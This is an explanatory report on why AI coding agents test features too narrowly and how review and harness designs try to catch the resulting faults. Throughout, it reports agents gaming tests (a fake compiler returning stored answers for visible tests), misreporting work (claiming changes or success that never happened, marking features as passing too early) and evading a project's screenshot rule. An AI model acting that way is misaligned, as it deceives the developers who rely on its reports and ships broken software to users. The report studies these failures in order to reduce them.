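Agents may also choose the narrower test partly because they lack the skill to write a broader one. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents write checks from written specifications, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. The agents' checks caught faults on most tasks, but they also enforced requirements that weren't in the specifications, so they rejected correct programs. An agent that writes its own end-to-end test of the export feature may likewise see failures caused by the test rather than the feature.

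### Training on tests that call functions

A language model learns to act as a coding agent partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this process for Alibaba's coding models. For tasks based on real code changes, the reward depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. The team calls such tests cheap and fairly robust, but says they cover "only a thin layer of intent".

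This type of reward depends only on the final state of the project. Suppose two agents write identical export code, but one tests it by calling the export function directly and the other runs a full browser test. Both get the same reward, although the second agent did more work. If the hidden tests also call the function directly, a broken export button lowers neither agent's reward. Over many tasks, a model could learn that a direct call is enough.

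Some benchmarks have the same bias. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 feature-building tasks from 24 Python projects. Each task description specifies the names, inputs and outputs of the feature's functions, and the solution must be "directly callable". Unit tests then call it. Without a fixed interface, a correct solution might fail the tests because it used a different function name. But the fixed interface also lets an agent get full marks without starting an application.

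This is a fair test for many Python packages, whose users call functions directly. But an agent may carry the habit of testing this way over to web applications. Zhou and colleagues built 3,825 environments with their method and suggest that it could also supply training tasks. They don't show that any company has trained a model on these environments.

Experiments show that rewards affect how agents test. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model to repair bugs and write a test for each repair. They rewarded it for correct repairs and for tests that failed on incorrect ones. They ran the model's tests from before and after training on the same set of correct and incorrect repairs. Among the repairs that passed, the share that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%.

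Rewarding only correct repairs produced about a third of the improvement that the full reward produced in the last stage of training. So a model can get better at fixing bugs while its tests improve much less. But the tests checked bug repairs, and no part of the reward depended on following a user path. The result shows that rewards can change an agent's tests, but it doesn't establish that existing rewards caused the shortcuts in commercial agents.

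The Qwen Team's data complicate the simplest training explanation, that models fit their code to narrow tests because doing so earns higher rewards. In 30% of training attempts, the model tailored its code too closely to the tests it could see. These attempts passed the final tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so the behaviour was linked to lower rewards. However, the model may have done this mainly on hard tasks, where it would have passed less often anyway.

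The Qwen team found that pass-or-fail tests were not enough to judge how a web page looks and responds, so for training it built a judge that operates the page in a live browser. If agents take shortcuts because their rewards never depend on the steps a user would take, this training should reduce them. *The Verification Horizon* reports better results on its benchmarks, but a model could produce better pages without having learned to test them in a browser itself.

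### Features that pass alone and fail together

The tests an agent can see strongly affect what it builds. When Zhou and colleagues showed agents the tests used to grade their work, the share of tasks solved rose from 10% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 20% to 63% for GPT-5.1-Codex. The comparison covered only 30 tasks, and because the agents were graded on the same tests they saw, we can't tell whether the features improved in ways the tests didn't measure.

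*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of tests to guide the agent and another to grade it. Its 30 tasks range from a small JSON parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine the same features as a user would, without adding requirements.

Nearly all the finished programs did very well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests. It could join two tables and group results, but it couldn't group results by a column from a joined table. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed.

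The gap was larger in larger projects. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of results exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

The agents had a specification stating that users would combine the features, so they could have written their own tests of the combinations. The results therefore fit the idea that agents treat visible tests as the goal, but the agents may instead have tried to make the features work together and failed.

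Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the average gap for the SQL database from 35 points to 9, so the agents could build much of what was missing once the visible tests covered it. But the gap grew by 25 points for a C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. Narrow visible tests seem to have caused most of the gap in the database task, but difficulty probably mattered more in others.

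Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", although they found deliberate exploits were rare. In the most striking one, a supposed C compiler compiled nothing and instead recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers from a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the search selected the fake for its higher visible score, so the agent was not solely responsible for the result.

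Human supervision doesn't remove the problem if the tests have a gap. The researchers also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human guidance. Its developers had tested it on a large, established set of valid programs. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs in the hidden tests that combined features, but it also accepted many invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

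### Requests that leave "done" undefined

A developer who writes "add an export button" hasn't said whether the agent should click the button, open the file or check that the file is complete. The agent has to decide when the feature is finished, and it's convenient to stop once the export function produces a correct file. The Qwen Team argues that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. For example, a developer may not think of users with 200,000 orders until the export fails for one of them.

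Clearer requests would probably help, but vague ones are not the whole cause, because agents in three of the studies did not do everything that clear requests asked. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a working original to copy and told them not to build the components as "monolithic demos". Gu and colleagues explicitly asked for maximum coverage. *SpecBench* described the combined use that its hidden tests would check.

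A request can describe the product clearly without saying how to test it. The instructions in the table experiment told agents without browser tests to verify that their components behaved like the original, but didn't say how. An agent could reasonably read "build and test" as a request for unit tests. To measure how much this matters, researchers would need to give agents the same task with and without an explicit instruction to use a browser, and record which tests they chose. The table experiment's three conditions didn't include that comparison.

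### Why session logs rarely reveal the cause

Suppose an agent calls the export function directly and then reports that the feature works. It may have had no browser. It may have had one but judged the export button too simple to fail, or learned in training that calling the function is enough. Or it may have read the request as being only about the function. The log would show the same commands in each case. Tang and colleagues often could not determine from their logs why an agent had gone wrong.

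An agent's own explanation doesn't settle the question either. If a developer asks why it didn't click the button, the agent may write a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did. Reasoning written before the decision, such as Claude's remark that its unit tests covered the logic, is better evidence, but it might leave out the real cause.

Experiments can give better evidence by changing one thing and repeating the task. They have shown that the choice of reward changes how well a model's tests catch faults, that wider visible tests sometimes lead to software whose features work together, and that a supervisor can get an agent that stopped early to test more. The evidence on cost and vague requests is weaker. Both are plausible reasons for not testing what the user does, but none of these studies varied either one and recorded whether agents switched to such a test.

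To check whether agents choose the narrower test to avoid the work of setting up the application, researchers could give half of them a running copy, with a browser open and a test user already logged in. If those agents still called the export function directly as often as the others, avoiding setup could not be the main reason.

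## How untested features get past review

After an agent tests the export function but not the button, its change usually goes through several more steps before it reaches users. The agent describes the change, continuous integration runs the project's tests, an AI reviewer may comment, and a developer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the main version of the program. A broken feature can get through all of these steps because they mostly deal with the code the agent changed, and the fault may be in code it didn't change.

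### A missing line in an unchanged file

Suppose the agent adds the "Export my data" button, the server code that queues the job, the export function and some unit tests. But it doesn't add the export function to `worker.js`, an older file that lists the functions a worker can run. When a user clicks the button, the server queues a job that no worker can run.

Reviewers read the agent's pull request as a diff, which shows the lines the agent added or removed and a few unchanged lines around each. The diff includes the button, the server code, the export function and the tests, all of which may be correct. It leaves out `worker.js` because the agent never edited that file.

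| Stage | What it works from | How the missing line could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | The agent's own account of its work | The agent rereads `worker.js` before writing |
| Automated checks | The project's tests | A test sends a job through a real worker |
| AI reviewer | The diff, and often the rest of the project | The reviewer looks up how workers find their functions |
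| Human reviewer | The diff, the description and the test results | The reviewer remembers the list, or starts the application and clicks the button |
| Merge | Approvals and passing checks | Nothing at this stage would reveal it |

The search page that kept requesting 100 results had a fault of this kind, because the agent had changed the service but not the page. A reviewer can still find such gaps by checking what calls the new code. In Upsquad's project, reviewers found all six unconnected components before release.

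### Eight pull requests and an idle agent

SAM is an open-source platform for running coding agents on a user's own cloud servers. Raph, who started the project, reviews changes and steers the design while agents write most of the code. Users could already open a workspace in the browser and chat with an agent there. The next feature had to work unattended. A user would type a task, and SAM would set up a virtual machine, start Claude Code there and give it the task. The agent would then do the work and open a pull request.

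Agents built the feature in eight pull requests, each with its own scope, acceptance criteria and tests. CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, commented on every pull request. The usual automated checks ran on every push, and the front-end package alone had 828 passing tests.

On 28 February, Raph submitted a task through the chat page in the first real test of the merged feature. SAM recorded the task, set up the machine and the workspace, registered an agent session and marked the task as in progress. The page showed the task as running, and the logs contained no errors. About half an hour later, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code still waiting for its first message.

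The last step of the setup called `createAgentSessionOnNode()`, which sent a request to a program on the virtual machine. That program only recorded the session in memory. It didn't start Claude Code until someone opened the workspace in a browser, and the first prompt also had to come from the browser. Raph probably started the idle agent himself when he opened the workspace. The older chat feature worked because anyone chatting with an agent has a browser open.

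Four of the eight pull requests came close to the missing step:

- The pull request for running the setup steps created the session and relied on the program on the virtual machine to do the rest.
- Another set out formally what that program's existing endpoints did.
- The pull request for chat sessions saved the task as a message, so that the browser could display it.
- The front-end pull request displayed messages and relied on the server to deliver the prompt.

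A reviewer who checked any of these pull requests against its acceptance criteria could reasonably have approved it. But nobody was assigned to get the prompt to Claude Code. No pull request contained a faulty attempt for a reviewer to catch, and no test covered that step.

The project's documents made the gap harder to notice. According to the specification, the task's description "becomes the first user-role message" in the chat session. That was true of the saved chat history, but the specification left out how the text would reach Claude Code. It also listed starting an agent session as already working, although the older system had the same gap.

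A second document, a map of the data flow, described the program on the virtual machine as starting a session with the task as its first prompt, and the agent as then working on its own. The map was a design, but the people and agents who later used it read it as a description of existing code, and nobody compared it with the code. The function's name supported the same mistake. Raph thinks the gap would have been obvious if the function had been named `registerAgentSession()`.

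CodeRabbit found real problems in every pull request, including possible crashes, but it did not catch the missing step. The repair took about 629 lines across 17 files and added an endpoint that starts Claude Code and sends it the prompt. SAM's rules for agents now require at least one test of the complete flow for every feature.

Raph argues that agents make this failure more likely because an agent builds only what the specification contains, whereas a human developer might have asked how the prompt would arrive. This is plausible, but human teams also miss work that falls between tasks, and one case without a human team for comparison can't establish it.

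### Descriptions that match the code

The agent's description of a pull request is often the first thing a reviewer reads. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Each pull request got one score, based on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. Only 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, had a serious mismatch.

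Gong and colleagues also sorted by hand 432 full or partial mismatches between pull request descriptions and code. The most common type, at 45.4%, was a description of changes the agent had not made. Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the false descriptions, but some of these pull requests were probably unfinished drafts. Over half of the pull requests with serious mismatches came from GitHub Copilot. The researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

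An empty diff is easy to catch. Push to Prod's *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* describes an agent that ran out of turns, resumed its task and reported success. A code review then found that it had committed nothing to the branch.

The export pull request would pass this kind of comparison because its description, "Adds an export button, a queue job and an export function", matches the diff exactly, even though the button doesn't work. The 1.7% is therefore compatible with the much higher rate of unfaithful claims in ordinary completion reports. The score also missed 45% of the serious mismatches in 600 pull requests that the researchers had labelled by hand.

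### AI reviewers and code outside the diff

An AI reviewer could find the missing line in `worker.js`. *The End of Code Review* (2026) makes a strong case for such reviewers, pointing out that a person reads a diff, while an agent can also read the full files, the whole test suite, the history of every changed function and the documentation. It can run the tests too.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers use these advantages. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Each task is a past change that introduced a bug, which someone found during review or after the merge. The AI reviewer received the project, the change and the author's description, and listed its findings in order of severity. A review counted as a catch if the known bug was among the top five findings.

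The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those that had got past human review, so an AI reviewer can catch many bugs that human reviewers miss.

The AI reviewers were more likely to catch bugs that were visible in the diff. With other factors held equal, the odds of catching them were 2.6 times the odds for bugs that required looking at other files, knowing the project or running the program. Only 46.1% of the open-source bugs were visible in the diff. In another 800 tasks from two very large private codebases, the share was 22.8%, and the AI reviewers did markedly worse.

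CRBugBench probably contains few faults like the missing line in `worker.js`. To trace a bug found after the merge, the researchers looked up which pull request had last touched the lines that the repair changed or deleted. A repair that only adds a line leaves no such lines to look up, so this method can't trace the bug. The 64.2% may therefore be too optimistic for missing connections.

The AI reviewers spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code. The larger models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Reviewers sometimes found a bug by running code. In the GitExtensions project, Opus 5 installed the build tools and showed that a file the program needed was missing from the published version.

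Some reviewers also trusted the author's description of what the code did. In a task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. SAM's developers made the same mistake with the flow map.

### Wrong repairs that had passed their tests

CRBugBench covers all kinds of changes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, focused on changes that had already passed a benchmark's tests, using 90 repairs to Django that agents had written. They classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, based on stricter tests and a later check of every label. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each repair at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models had the issue text and the project's code, and could write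 and run tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong repairs accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Even at the best setting, 25 of the 55 wrong repairs passed review. The reviewers seldom rejected correct repairs. Opus rejected two of the 35 at every setting.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong repair, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong but approved it anyway. These approvals may have been fair, because the stricter tests sometimes require more than the original issue did. Another model judged that the issue did not require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, and clearly required it for only six. Opus at high effort accepted one of those six. The 45% therefore probably overstates how often Opus approves a serious fault, but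 six repairs are too few to give a better figure.

Two of the three researchers belong to Trust My Bot, a project whose software uses AI reviewers to check every push. The researchers found that no setting reliably stopped wrong repairs, a result unfavorable to the project's own product.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found lower detection rates than CRBugBench, with the best systems catching about a third of known defects. Two of the three systems it tested could neither run code nor use tools, which may explain part of the difference. The third, Gemini Code Assist, made comments that were useful 78.0% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the known defects. Similarly, CodeRabbit made helpful comments on every SAM pull request but none about the most important fault. A developer who judges an AI reviewer by the quality of its comments could easily trust it too much.

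### The question a reviewer gets

AI reviewers find more when someone asks about a specific risk. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* reports one blogger's experiment of 3,000 trials, in which five models wrote code for ten common jobs and then reviewed it. Each job had a typical fault that appears only in production. The models caught the fault 13% of the time when the blogger simply asked for a review, but explained it every time when the blogger asked about the relevant situation.

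One task was to export a database table to a file. The code loaded the entire table into memory before writing anything, but a review described it as handling one row at a time. When asked what would happen with 500 million rows, the models worked out that the server would run out of memory.

A direct question reveals much of the answer, so the 100% result doesn't show what a reviewer would find unaided. The 13% result is more informative, though it is based on ten faults chosen by one blogger. The models did worst on the faults furthest from the code. One such fault was a scheduler that ran every task twice when two copies of the program were running. Four of the five models never mentioned it in an open review, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time.

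A small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) had a similar result. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as counting errors at the end of a list, in every run. For bugs that broke an unwritten rule, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The rule that every new job must also appear in `worker.js` may be unwritten too. An AI reviewer is more likely to discover it if the developer asks which worker will run the job instead of asking for any concerns.

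### Who reads an agent's changes

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked public projects on GitHub and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by coding agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests by people.

The developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to review 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. That developer knows what the feature should do, which helps, but may also have just read the agent's report that it works. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if this developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

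AI agents review many of the pull requests that coding agents open. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agents' pull requests in popular projects. Among those with a recorded review, 7,625 had reviews only from agents, 1,316 only from people and 4,034 from both. These counts may leave out maintainers who read a change without commenting.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, found that developers merged 45.20% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.37% of those reviewed only by humans. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the type of reviewer mattered.

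Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) trusted agents' pull requests less at first than human ones. They gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations, and were more likely to withhold approval if they remained unsure. But they reported largely the same kinds of checks for both. Checks that are enough when a colleague has used the feature may not be enough when an agent has only called a function.

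### What 36 programmers checked after a pass

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study that observed how 36 people checked a coding agent's work, rather than surveying them about what they do. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks in which the agent wrote one function from a written brief. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

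Participants had to pass hidden checks before handing in each task. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the checks but broke a requirement.

The researchers had usable results for 71 of the tasks with silent defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them.

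| What happened after the checks passed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant did no further checking | 6 |
| The participant checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
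| The participant tested for the defect, recognised it and fixed it | 26 |
| The participant fixed the defect in another way, such as by reading and editing the code | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did more than rely on the passing checks, but the extra check usually could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance would not have been zero.

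Participants rarely knew when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Checking improved with feedback. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. More of their checks targeted the defect, and they recognised it more often, although they didn't check more frequently. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

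A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six participants. If the pattern is real, people who review agents' work all day may often be less careful, since most of that work passes.

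Professional developers might do better on their own products. The advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects and the beginners 16.7%, although these groups had only seven and six members. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort. On the other hand, each task was a single function, so participants could see all the relevant code, and running the function covered the whole user path. A defect in a file the agent never changed would probably be harder to find.

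### Maintainers and changes that pass the tests

The testing organisation METR has run two studies in which people reviewed agents' changes after automated tests had scored them. In August 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the original developers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time.

METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests themselves and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the original tests, but one of those still had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request ready to merge.

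The second study, METR (2026), was larger and used the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They could not run the project's usual checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests.

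Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR used that figure as the baseline for the models. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

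The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. METR charts the proportions for each model but gives no total for functional faults. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes these faults as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. Many of the other rejected changes may have worked and failed only on style or project standards, so the rejection rate does not mean that half of the passing changes were broken.

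The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after review. The models are now well over a year old, and METR suggests that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Even so, experienced maintainers did not treat a pass as enough, and they found some functional faults just by reading code that had passed.

Maintainers have an advantage in review because they know the surrounding project. A maintainer who wrote `worker.js` may remember that every new job needs a line there, while a developer who has left most of the code to agents may never have opened the file.

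### Trying the feature after the merge

Some developers find the fault only when they use the merged feature. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a redesign of an app's festival pages. The server code compiled, all 543 end-to-end tests passed and the screenshots looked fine, so Meiklejohn merged the redesign. On the live site, the main image was a solid black rectangle, and nobody could click the cards on the index page.

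Meiklejohn had tried to prevent this through the project's pull request template, which required the author to confirm that a screenshot of the change working was attached. The agent ignored the rule and kept finding new ways to ignore it as Meiklejohn made the wording stricter. Opening the page and clicking around was still the check that worked.

Other developers catch such faults before the merge or release. Willison tries features himself, and Rajiv's review caught the missing database column. Cases like these are probably underreported, because a developer who catches a dead button in two minutes has little reason to write about it.

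If nobody tries the feature, the fault can last for days or weeks, as it did with Meiklejohn's concert worker and Basedash's daily digest.

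## Getting agents to test the real path

A developer can find a broken export button by clicking it. Several remedies try to make an agent do the same before it reports success. They change the agent's instructions, its tools, who checks its work, or what its final report must contain.

### A feature list on which everything starts as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness for projects too big for one session. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, so a large project needs several sessions, and each one starts with no memory of the last.

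Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 build web applications such as a copy of claude.ai, its chat site. In early sessions, the agent tended to attempt everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half built. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that earlier ones had made progress, and declare the job done. It also marked features as complete too easily. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, it ran unit tests or sent requests with curl but missed that the feature didn't work for a user.

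In the new harness, the first session builds no features. The agent writes a script that starts the application, a progress log, and a list of everything a user should be able to do. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had over 200 items. Each has a series of steps and a field called `passes`, which starts as `false`. An entry for the export button might look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
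  "description": "A user can export their data",
  "steps": [
    "Log in and open the account page",
    "Click 'Export my data'",
    "Wait for the download link",
    "Open the file and check the orders and messages in it"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both of Anthropic, describe what happens in every later session.

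1. The agent reads the progress log.
2. It starts the application and runs a quick test. For the chat site, it opened a chat, sent a message and waited for a reply.
3. It picks one feature that doesn't pass yet.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a real browser, using a tool called Puppeteer.
5. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and changes `passes` to `true`.
6. If any features remain, the harness starts another session.

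An agent that has only called the export function hasn't completed any of the four steps in the entry. It also can't choose a test to suit the code it has just written, because the steps came before the code. The quick test at the start of a session can reveal that the previous session broke something.

But the agent that builds the feature also changes the field, so the list works only if the agent follows the rule. Anthropic chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one, and it told the agent that removing or editing tests was "unacceptable". Neither measure stops an agent from writing `true` after a unit test. *YOLO MODE* (2026), a prompt template for a coding agent, tells the agent to skip browser testing and mark features as passing after a linter and a type check. The template comes with a warning that it is for prototypes only, but no one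 can tell from the finished list alone which rule the agent followed.

The browser tool also couldn't show Claude the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used them had more bugs. Anthropic reported dramatic improvements from browser testing, but as ZenML points out, it gave no bug rates or measured comparison with a simpler setup.

### A second agent that clicks through the application

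Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, published in March 2026, describes a design in which the agent that builds the application no longer makes the final judgement on its own work. In it, Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at the company, reports that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with a clear right answer.

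A separate evaluator doesn't fix this by itself, because it is also a language model and tends to grade other models' output generously. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

The design has three agents. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out technical details because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built on the specification. The generator writes the code, one feature at a time. The evaluator uses Playwright to click through the running application as a user would, and also checks the server's replies and the database.

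Before writing any code for a feature, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. The evaluator then grades the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the generator gets the work back with a list of faults.

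This agreement specifies how the feature will be tested, which a request like "add an export button" does not. If the generator proposed to verify the export by calling a function instead of clicking the button, the evaluator could object before the generator wrote any code.

### Two attempts at a game maker

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and the full harness, both running Opus 4.5. He asked for a program to make simple retro video games, with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games.

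The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible at first. Prabaker and Wilson describe a drawing canvas, a colour palette and, in play mode, a display of score and health. But the game didn't respond to the keyboard, so nobody could play it. The code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this.

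The full harness took six hours and cost $200, about 22 times as much. The game it built was playable, although a character could sink into a platform and one wall was too high to jump over.

The agreed criteria were detailed, with 27 for the level editor alone. Anthropic lists three of the faults that the evaluator found:

- A tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. The function `fillRectangle` existed, but releasing the mouse button didn't trigger it properly.
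- The delete key did nothing, because it required two settings and clicking a character set only one of them.
- Requests to reorder animation frames failed. The server took the word "reorder" in the address for a frame number and returned an error.

In the first case, a direct call to `fillRectangle` might well have succeeded. Prabaker says the third fault had passed the unit tests.

These findings are good evidence that an agent with a browser can catch broken connections. The comparison between the two programs is weaker evidence, because each kind of run was done only once and the planner had expanded the request into 16 features. The single agent had no planner, no evaluator and far less money to spend. It might have noticed the dead keys if someone had told it to play the game before finishing.

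### Lenient evaluators and better models

An evaluator can take verification shortcuts too. In early runs, this one found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the program. It also tested superficially and rarely tried unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for places where he disagreed with its judgement, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Even then, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features that a user reaches only after several clicks.

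When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed parts of the harness to see which ones still mattered. The new model could build for more than two hours without having the work divided up, so he moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the model handled well alone, but it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

One such task was to build a music production program that runs in the browser. In the first round, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture sound from the microphone. The whole run cost $124.70, including $10.39 for the evaluator's three checks and $42.77 for the two rounds of building that followed its feedback. Claude could operate the program but couldn't hear it, and Prabaker and Wilson report that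 people who listened to a song it had made thought the music was poor.

Better models also removed the need to restart agents partway through a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't fully solve this, so the harness had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Anthropic dropped these resets after finding that Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, although in his talk Prabaker dates the change to the next model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the episode to argue that developers should keep questioning the assumptions about a model that are built into its harness. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, so developers would need to test again whether an evaluator is worth its cost.

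Claude Code now has a `/goal` command that also separates the agent doing the work from the model judging it. Whenever the agent tries to stop, a second, usually smaller model decides whether the work meets a condition the developer has set. In VentureBeat's example, the condition is that all the tests in one folder pass and the linter finds nothing. The second model can apply that condition correctly and still let the agent stop when the export button does nothing.

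### Seventeen ways to ask for a check

Anthropic's accounts describe a handful of runs, but *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, from October 2026, has measurements for 17 ways of checking an agent's work. Researchers from Cornell University and Alibaba tested them with seven coding models on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, whose tasks agents carry out in a terminal. With no added check, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

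| When the check happens | What the harness does | Change on Terminal-Bench, in points | Change on SWE-bench, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Tells the agent to run its work before finishing | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| During the work | Reminds the agent after edits | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| When the agent tries to stop | Asks it to check again, or rejects the work | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
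| Before acceptance | Has a separate model review the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The ranges cover the different designs in each group, averaged over the seven models.

Some designs in the third group sent the agent a message saying that an automated check had found its work incomplete, whether or not that was true. The agent kept working, which often helped but raised the cost to between 1.5 and 1.8 times the original. Independent review cost at most 1.25 times the original, including the repairs, partly because the reviewer was a cheap model.

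This reviewer, called a critic, starts with a fresh context. It gets the task, the agent's changes and access to the agent's working environment. First it lists the task's requirements and weights them by importance. Then it must check each one by running the finished work as a user would. It can't just call the code directly or rely on passing tests alone. If it can't run the decisive check, for example because a service or password is missing, it must answer "unverified" and explain why. The agent then uses the critic's findings to revise its work.

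In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python. It tested valid and invalid transactions, found that the results matched the original's, and reported success. The critic then tried a transaction that took an account below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version left out, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced and fixed the fault, and its program passed the final grading.

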